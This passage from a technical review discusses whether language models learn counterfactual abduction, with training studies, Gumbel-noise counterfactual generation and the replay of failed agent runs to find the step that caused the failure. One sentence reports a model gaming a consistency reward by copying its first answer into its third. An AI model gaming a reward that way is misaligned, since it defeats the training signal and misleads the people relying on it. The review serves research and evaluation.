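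Vashishtha and colleagues report that supervised training fails outside the family it was trained on while reinforcement learning generalizes, but the scores are more mixed. Supervised training improved multi_r at every model size, including from 7.4% to 20.7% for the smallest model. That model also scored much higher on if_else after supervised training (44.4%) than after reinforcement learning (20.2%). The 8.1% score on while programs is a large relative gain, but more than nine in ten answers were still wrong.

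Part of the gain on if_else probably comes from listing answers more completely. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 38.8% on if_else, nearly three times its exact-match score, so it often found some of the valid outputs. Rewarding complete lists teaches a model to keep looking after it finds one valid output.

The judge that scored written solutions gave the reinforcement-trained models the highest marks for planning on every family, but marked them down for execution on the multi_r and while families. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right strategy and were held back by arithmetic. But, as with the untrained models, the planning score partly measures which method a model prefers, so it does not by itself show that they learned abduction.

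Vashishtha and colleagues report the gap between revealed and hidden versions only for untrained models. The trained models' scores on the revealed versions are also needed, because practice on thousands of programs should make a model better at running programs. That would raise its score on hidden versions even if it recovered r no more often than before.

### A case where reinforcement learning lost

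Lu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on causal models with ten true-or-false variables, using Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The prompt gives the whole graph and every probability, and the answer is a probability distribution.

The hidden variables in these models are coin flips. Each variable has a separate biased coin for every combination of its causes' values, and takes the result of the coin that matches their actual values. Suppose X is a fair coin toss, and Y is 1 with probability 1/4 if X = 0 and 1/2 if X = 1. We observe Y = 1 but not X. How likely is it that Y would have been 1 if X had been set to 1?

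The interventional answer is 1/2. But seeing Y = 1 raises the probability that X was 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. If X was 1, the coin for X = 1 must have landed on 1. If X was 0, that coin wasn't used, and its chance of landing on 1 is still 1/2. So the counterfactual answer is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Lu and colleagues' questions require the same reasoning over up to ten variables.

The first three score columns cover the 712 test questions where the observation and intervention measurably changed the answer, and the last two cover all 8,000 questions.

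| Model size | Untrained | Reinforcement | Supervised | Reinforcement, all questions | Supervised, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 38.3 | 44.3 |
| 7 billion | 7.3 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 66.2 | 51.0 |
| 32 billion | 11.0 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 73.3 | 59.2 |

On the 712 questions, supervised training scored higher than reinforcement learning at every model size, but by only 12 questions at each of the two larger sizes, and all the scores were poor. Over all 8,000 questions, reinforcement learning scored much higher at those two sizes. Its lead came from questions that a model could answer with the variable's ordinary distribution, as if nothing had been observed or changed. Reinforcement learning made the larger models better at calculating such distributions. They learned to sum over one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one very large sum, and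 they made fewer mistakes.

Training did not teach the models to infer the coins. In the reasoning that Lu and colleagues read, no model tried to, even after training. The smallest model mostly stopped calculating and guessed instead, probably because its calculations had rarely earned a reward.

The best evidence that the counterfactual training taught nothing specific to counterfactuals is that Lu and colleagues' models did slightly better on the 712 counterfactual questions after reinforcement learning on associational questions alone than after training on counterfactual questions. The 7-billion-parameter model got 14.7% right after associational training and 13.6% after counterfactual training. The 32-billion-parameter model got about 18% right after associational training, also slightly more than after counterfactual training.

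### Do the two findings conflict?

The two papers' results conflict less than the headline findings suggest, partly because the papers use "supervised" to mean different things. Vashishtha and colleagues' supervised models learned to copy a stronger model's long reasoning. In Lu and colleagues' main comparison, the supervised models learned to output the two probabilities immediately, with no reasoning. It is hard to see how such a model could carry out the steps in the coin example, so its small lead is unlikely to reflect better abduction.

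The inference is also much harder in Lu and colleagues' questions. A language model can find r in a short program by trying seven values, but a ten-variable causal model can have dozens of coins, and the answer depends on their exact probabilities.

A model's initial skill matters because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model sometimes gets right. Both papers show signs of this. Lu and colleagues' smallest model stopped reasoning, and Vashishtha and colleagues' smallest model gained far less from reinforcement learning on if_else than the larger ones did.

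In over 90% of Lu and colleagues' test questions, the observation and intervention did not measurably change the answer. They describe removing these questions as a step in the analysis, so the training questions probably had a similar mix. If so, a model could earn most of its rewards without abduction. Training only on questions where the observation matters would be a fairer test.

Both results are compatible with the idea that reinforcement learning improves the skills that a model already has and that the reward depends on. Those skills may include recovering r in Vashishtha and colleagues' programs, but they did not include recovering the coins in Lu and colleagues' models.

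### Training on simulators that grow

Starting with easy cases is one way around the problem of starting skill. Astorga and colleagues did this with programs that a language model extends one variable at a time, which they call causal simulators. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on versions with two, four, six and eight variables in turn. At each stage the model attempted the questions, and they fine-tuned it to imitate those of its own solutions that reached a correct answer. Working up through the sizes beat training only on the smallest or only on the largest, with the same number of questions.

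All the hidden variables in these simulators are discrete, taking values such as "low" or "high". Astorga and colleagues chose this so that a model would not fail for lack of the calculus that continuous variables can require. The model must still perform abduction by finding hidden values that reproduce the observation. This is often less mechanical than with continuous variables, because several combinations may fit and there may be no equation to invert. Miller and colleagues' lemma does not cover these cases.

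Astorga and colleagues enumerate the combinations that fit, run the altered program on each, and accept any of the resulting answers. This is more lenient than exact match, because a model asked about x = 1 in the x·r mod 6 example could answer either 2 or 5, so it could stop at the first r that works. They also ask the model for the hidden values that the question leaves out. This catches a model that ignores the observed run even on questions like the one about x = 3, where the run doesn't affect the output.

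Training raised the model's score from 14.7% to 39.2% on new simulators with nonsense variable names, close to GPT-5.5's 44.7%. On simulators about medicine, which it had not trained on, its score rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, well below GPT-5.5's 60.9%. Qwen3-4B, a newer model of similar size, scored 39.6% on the medical simulators without this training.

These scores combine equal numbers of interventional and counterfactual questions, so a model that got every intervention right and every counterfactual wrong would score 50%. Accuracy on both types rose with more training, which is encouraging, but better forward calculation would also raise both. Astorga and colleagues caution that their results don't guarantee that a model has learned the causal mechanisms.

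### A check that needs no abduction

Programs and simulators supply correct answers to train on, but most real questions come without them. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signal that doesn't require correct answers, called double counterfactual consistency. A model answers a question, answers it again with one thing changed, and answers a third time with the change undone. The first and third answers should match.

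They use this to score models, to discard inconsistent answers and try again, and as a reward in reinforcement learning. Discarding and retrying took about four attempts per question on average and could improve accuracy on altered maths and programming problems.

Lin and colleagues say that the check verifies intervention and counterfactual prediction. They don't mention abduction, and the check doesn't require it. For example, a model could ignore the fact that the plant grew 5 centimetres on one dose and treat it as an average plant. It would then predict 4 centimetres for two doses instead of 7. If asked to suppose three doses instead, it would say 6, and when the change was undone it would say 4 again. The model would pass the check even though all three answers were wrong.

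This is partly by design, because Lin and colleagues want to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so a model can pass with a wrong first answer. Their test questions also come from ordinary maths and coding benchmarks, so the model usually has to undo a stated change to the problem. The check is even weaker as a training reward, because a model that writes all three answers in one go can copy the first into the third. They had to stop training early to prevent this, and suggest generating the three answers separately when copying is a concern.

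Asking for the answers separately also allows a version of the test that does involve the hidden variable. We could tell a model that the plant grew 5 centimetres on one dose and ask how much it would have grown on two. In a fresh conversation, we give the model only its own answer, as the observed growth on two doses, and ask about one. A model that infers U answers 7 and then 5. A model that treats every plant as average answers 4 and then 2, so it fails because it doesn't get back to 5. But a model that just repeats the growth it was given would answer 5 both times and pass, so we still need to check the answers against the equations.

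### What would show that a model learned abduction

The simplest evidence would be scores on the revealed and hidden versions before and after training. Suppose a model goes from 50% to 90% on revealed questions and from 15% to 27% on hidden ones. The hidden score is 30% of the revealed score both times, so better calculation could explain the whole gain on hidden questions. If the model instead went from 50% to 60% on revealed questions and from 15% to 48% on hidden ones, the ratio would rise from 30% to 80%, and most of the gain on hidden questions would have to come from recovering the hidden value or using it.

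Training a second group of models only on revealed versions would strengthen the comparison. If they did as well on hidden questions as the models trained on hidden ones, the practice in abduction would have added nothing. Lu and colleagues' training on different levels is close to this design, and on their questions the practice in abduction added nothing. Vashishtha and colleagues' programs would be easy to use in the same way.

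Transfer to new problems is evidence that a model learned to infer the hidden state only if those problems require that inference. The gains on word problems show that reinforcement learning taught something more general than the layout of if_else programs. But a model can solve some of those problems by scaling up the observed total, so separate scores for the flat-fee problems, where scaling fails, would be more informative.

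A model that reliably recovers r may have learned only to solve for the hidden number and then run the program forwards. We could test this by asking questions where that routine gives the wrong answer. For example, the program returned 24 for x = 20, so r was 4. Had x been 10 in that run, the output would have been −6. If somebody instead runs the program again with x = 10 and a new random r from 2 to 8, the earlier run is irrelevant, and the output could be any whole number from −8 to −2.

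A model that understands why it inferred r will keep the value for the first question and discard it for the second, while one that has only learned the routine will answer −6 to both. None of these training studies reports such a test, although the same programs could generate as many of these questions as needed.

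## Replaying a language model's own run with one thing changed

The same two questions, about a past run and about a new one, come up when the program is a language model. Companies use language models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by calling tools such as search engines and booking sites. When an agent fails, people often ask whether it would have succeeded with a different instruction. Changing the instruction and running the agent again answers only the interventional question of whether a new run would succeed.

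Suppose an agent books hotel rooms. The booking site is down on 10% of days, and, independently, the agent misreads the date in 10% of runs. Either problem makes the booking fail, so 19% of runs fail. Adding an instruction to double-check the date prevents every misreading, so 90% of runs succeed.

Yesterday's run failed, and with the new instruction it would have succeeded only if the site was up. The old instruction fails on 19% of all runs, and on 0.9 × 10% = 9% of all runs it fails with the site up, so the counterfactual probability of success is 9/19, or 47%. If a log shows that the site was down yesterday, the probability is 0. But someone who reruns the agent today will probably see it succeed and credit the new instruction, even though the old one would have worked 81% of the time.

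*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same confusion in models that generate video of what a car's camera would record. Such a model gets the start of a recorded drive and a new path for the car, but not the rest of the recording. In one recording, a red car later pulls out of a side street. When the researchers asked for a video in which the camera car had accelerated, the red car was missing, though it would still have pulled out.

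A counterfactual answer for an agent has to keep both the randomness in the model's choice of words and the hidden state of the agent's environment from the original run.

### Reusing the model's random choices

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, the scores determine the tokens' probabilities, and software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A fresh run uses new random numbers, so the same instruction can produce different text.

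In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) treat text generation as a structural causal model. They assume that the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns it. This noise is the hidden variable, because everything else follows from the text so far.

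Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a changed instruction would make them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. We can use the log probabilities as scores. In the table, we apply the same noise to the scores before and after the change.

| Token | Noise | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.59 | −1.51 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.11 | −0.19 |

B wins both before and after the change. If C's noise had been 1.0, B would still have won before the change, but C would have won after it, with a total of 0.31.

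Anyone who runs the model can record the noise and reuse it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays noise this way to generate a version of a student's writing that stays close to the original but is meant to get a different score.

If only the text was saved, we have to infer the noise, which is the abduction step. All we know is that B had the largest total of score plus noise. Ravfogel and colleagues draw a random value for that total, draw the other totals on the condition that they are smaller, and subtract the scores to get the noise. Many noise values fit the text, so the answer to the counterfactual question is a probability.

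To win both times, B must beat each rival at that rival's higher probability, which is 0.5 for A (before the change) and 0.5 for C (after it). The chance of this is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.3/1.3. Dividing by 0.3, the chance that B won the first time, gives the chance that it wins again, which is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Otherwise the token changes to C. It never changes to A, because A had already lost to B and its score has since fallen. In a fresh run, the chance of B is 0.3.

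Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then worked out how 75 of its original sentences about the Louvre in Paris would have read after the edit. In 54.6% of them, the museum was now in Rome. Other details also changed, such as who founded it and when.

### A different sampler gives a different answer

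Instead of using Gumbel noise, software can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, and pick the token whose piece contains a random number.

With the pieces in the order A, B, C, B's piece runs from 0.5 to 0.8 before the change, so choosing B means the random number was in that range. After the change, C's piece runs from 0.5 to 1, so the same number is certain to pick C. If the order is B, A, C instead, B's piece runs from 0 to 0.3 both before and after the change, so the same number is certain to pick B again.

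| Method | Chance of B after the change | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, reused | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Interval in the order A, B, C, same number | 0 | 1 |
| Interval in the order B, A, C, same number | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh run with any of these samplers | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Like the two coin models, these samplers agree on every experiment and disagree about the past.

One argument for Gumbel noise is that it always satisfies counterfactual stability, a condition from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Under this condition, the observed token can change to another only if the other token's probability was multiplied by a larger factor. Dividing an interval among the tokens can violate it. Suppose A's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2, while B and C each rise from 0.3 to 0.4. With the order A, B, C, a third of the random numbers that gave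 B would now give C, although the probabilities of B and C grew by the same factor.

Stability doesn't determine which mechanism to use, though. Both interval answers in the table satisfy it, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that some other mechanisms always do, citing work such as *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021). They do prove that, with three or more tokens, Gumbel noise is the only choice if every token gets independent noise from the same distribution and the token with the largest total is selected.

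We have to assume a mechanism only when we have the text but don't know how the software picked the tokens. With the sampling code and the random numbers, we can work out what the run would have produced. If the code divides an interval in the order A, B, C, then the run would have produced C.

### A request to a phone network

For an agent that acts on something outside itself, we need to keep more than the noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile phone network. An operator types a request, and a small language model, Llama 3 8B, turns it into settings such as the number of users and the traffic load. The network runs and returns its speeds and delays, and the model writes a report. The operator then asks what report the model would have written if the request had been different.

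Farzaneh and colleagues reuse the model's recorded noise, but they have no record of the hidden conditions in the network, so they train a neural network on simulated runs to infer them from the settings and results. They then give the model the new request, run the simulator under the inferred conditions and have the model write a new report.

They compared this with starting afresh, either on the network or on the simulator. The network was itself a detailed emulation, so they could find the true counterfactual by rerunning it with the same random seed. The table gives the average errors over 100 test cases and how often GPT-4 judged each method's report closest to the true one.

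| Method | Error in speed | Error in delay | Closest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with inferred conditions | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Fresh run on the network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh run on the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

Replay did better even though it used the simplified simulator. Inferring the conditions of the original run helped more than access to the network itself. Inferring them would probably be harder with a real network, because the simulator here shares its software and layout with the emulation. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reused noise and how much from the inferred conditions.

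Farzaneh and colleagues' method can also produce a set of possible reports to allow for uncertainty about the conditions. They tune it on 150 earlier cases so that the set contains an adequate report as often as the operator requires. This tuning needs the true counterfactual for each case, which isn't available from a real network.

### Whether to hold the words or the meaning fixed

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that keeping the token noise can be a mistake. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We ask what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the lion. The choice of "2" is evidence of noise that favours the token "2", so reusing that noise makes the agent more likely to face the lion. They say a sensible answer would make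 cautious actions more likely.

Their method labels each action with its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and applies abduction to the label instead of the tokens. In the new situation, it then favours actions that fit the inferred label. Because it needs only samples of the model's output, it also works on models whose scores are private.

In one test, they altered GPT2-XL to write about women instead of men and asked how 250 of its biographies would have read. The subject's most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with token noise. In another, they changed a word in the prompt for a Reddit comment. The comment's main emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with token noise. The gaps were smaller when a language model, rather than people, chose the categories (12% against 38% for the biographies, and 27% against 54% for the comments).

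These results show that the method keeps the label it was built to keep, but there was no true counterfactual to check whether the label would have stayed the same.

What to hold fixed depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to know what the software would have done needs to hold the token noise fixed, even if the agent would then have faced the lion. Someone using the agent to simulate a person needs to hold its caution fixed instead of the option number. Pona and colleagues partly have this second use in mind, since they mention agents that model real-world systems.

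### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers also want to know which step caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt to take a model through Pearl's three steps. The model reads a log, infers a hidden reason for a suspicious action (such as a false assumption), proposes a correction, and predicts the next three to five turns to judge whether the task would have succeeded. The prompt also numbers the steps in the log. The table gives the percentage of logs for which the model, gpt-oss-120b, named the right step.

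| Prompt | 126 algorithm-generated logs | 58 hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 16.67 | 12.07 |
| Full three-step prompt | 47.46 | 29.31 |
| Without abduction | 41.11 | 20.69 |
| Without prediction | 40.32 | 17.24 |
| Without step numbers | 17.78 | – |

The gain is large, but most of it depends on the step numbers. Without them, the three-step prompt scored about one point higher than the ordinary one. Comparing it with an ordinary prompt that has numbered steps would isolate the effect of causal reasoning, but Weng and colleagues don't report that comparison. Removing abduction lowered the score on the hand-crafted logs by 8.62 points, or five logs out of 58. In another of their comparisons, what appears to be the same full prompt scored only 23.10% on these logs, so differences between runs may be nearly as large as the effect of abduction.

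This method doesn't run the agents again, so the model's prediction may be wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by keeping everything before it, having the agent choose that step again, and letting the run continue many times. This is a Level 2 test because changing a step can't affect the steps before it.

Shah warns that redoing one step also redoes all the later ones. In the hotel example, suppose the agent misread the date while the site was up. Redoing its greeting would seem to fix 90% of such runs, but only because the agent gets to read the date again. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. Reusing the same randomness in both versions would isolate a step's own effect, but this is hard once the texts diverge, which can happen quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*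 (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action and reran the agent, and its next action matched the original only 28.1% of the time.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) have a model read a failed agent run and replace one action, and the original agent then continues from there five times. The model's score is the success rate of these continuations minus the rate in a placebo condition, where the agent's own action is replayed at that step. This controls for the agent succeeding just because it got another try. They kept only failures that recurred in at least four of five replays, so luck played little part and the interventional and counterfactual answers should nearly agree. On 62 such failures, Grok 4.7 did best of 13 recent models, raising the success rate by 51.3 points, but the differences between models were not statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not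 be repaired by any model.

All these tests need to restore the environment as it was, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it made every copy match the original. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem.

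Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs passed all their checks, and resetting the random number generator before each step raised that to 68. Most of the other differences were only in printed text, such as login expiry times. In one case, though, two replays with identical outputs and databases stored different data after the same request for a password reset code, because their random number generators were in different positions. So a replay can match the old run's records without being in the same hidden state, and that difference can change the result of the new action a counterfactual replay takes.
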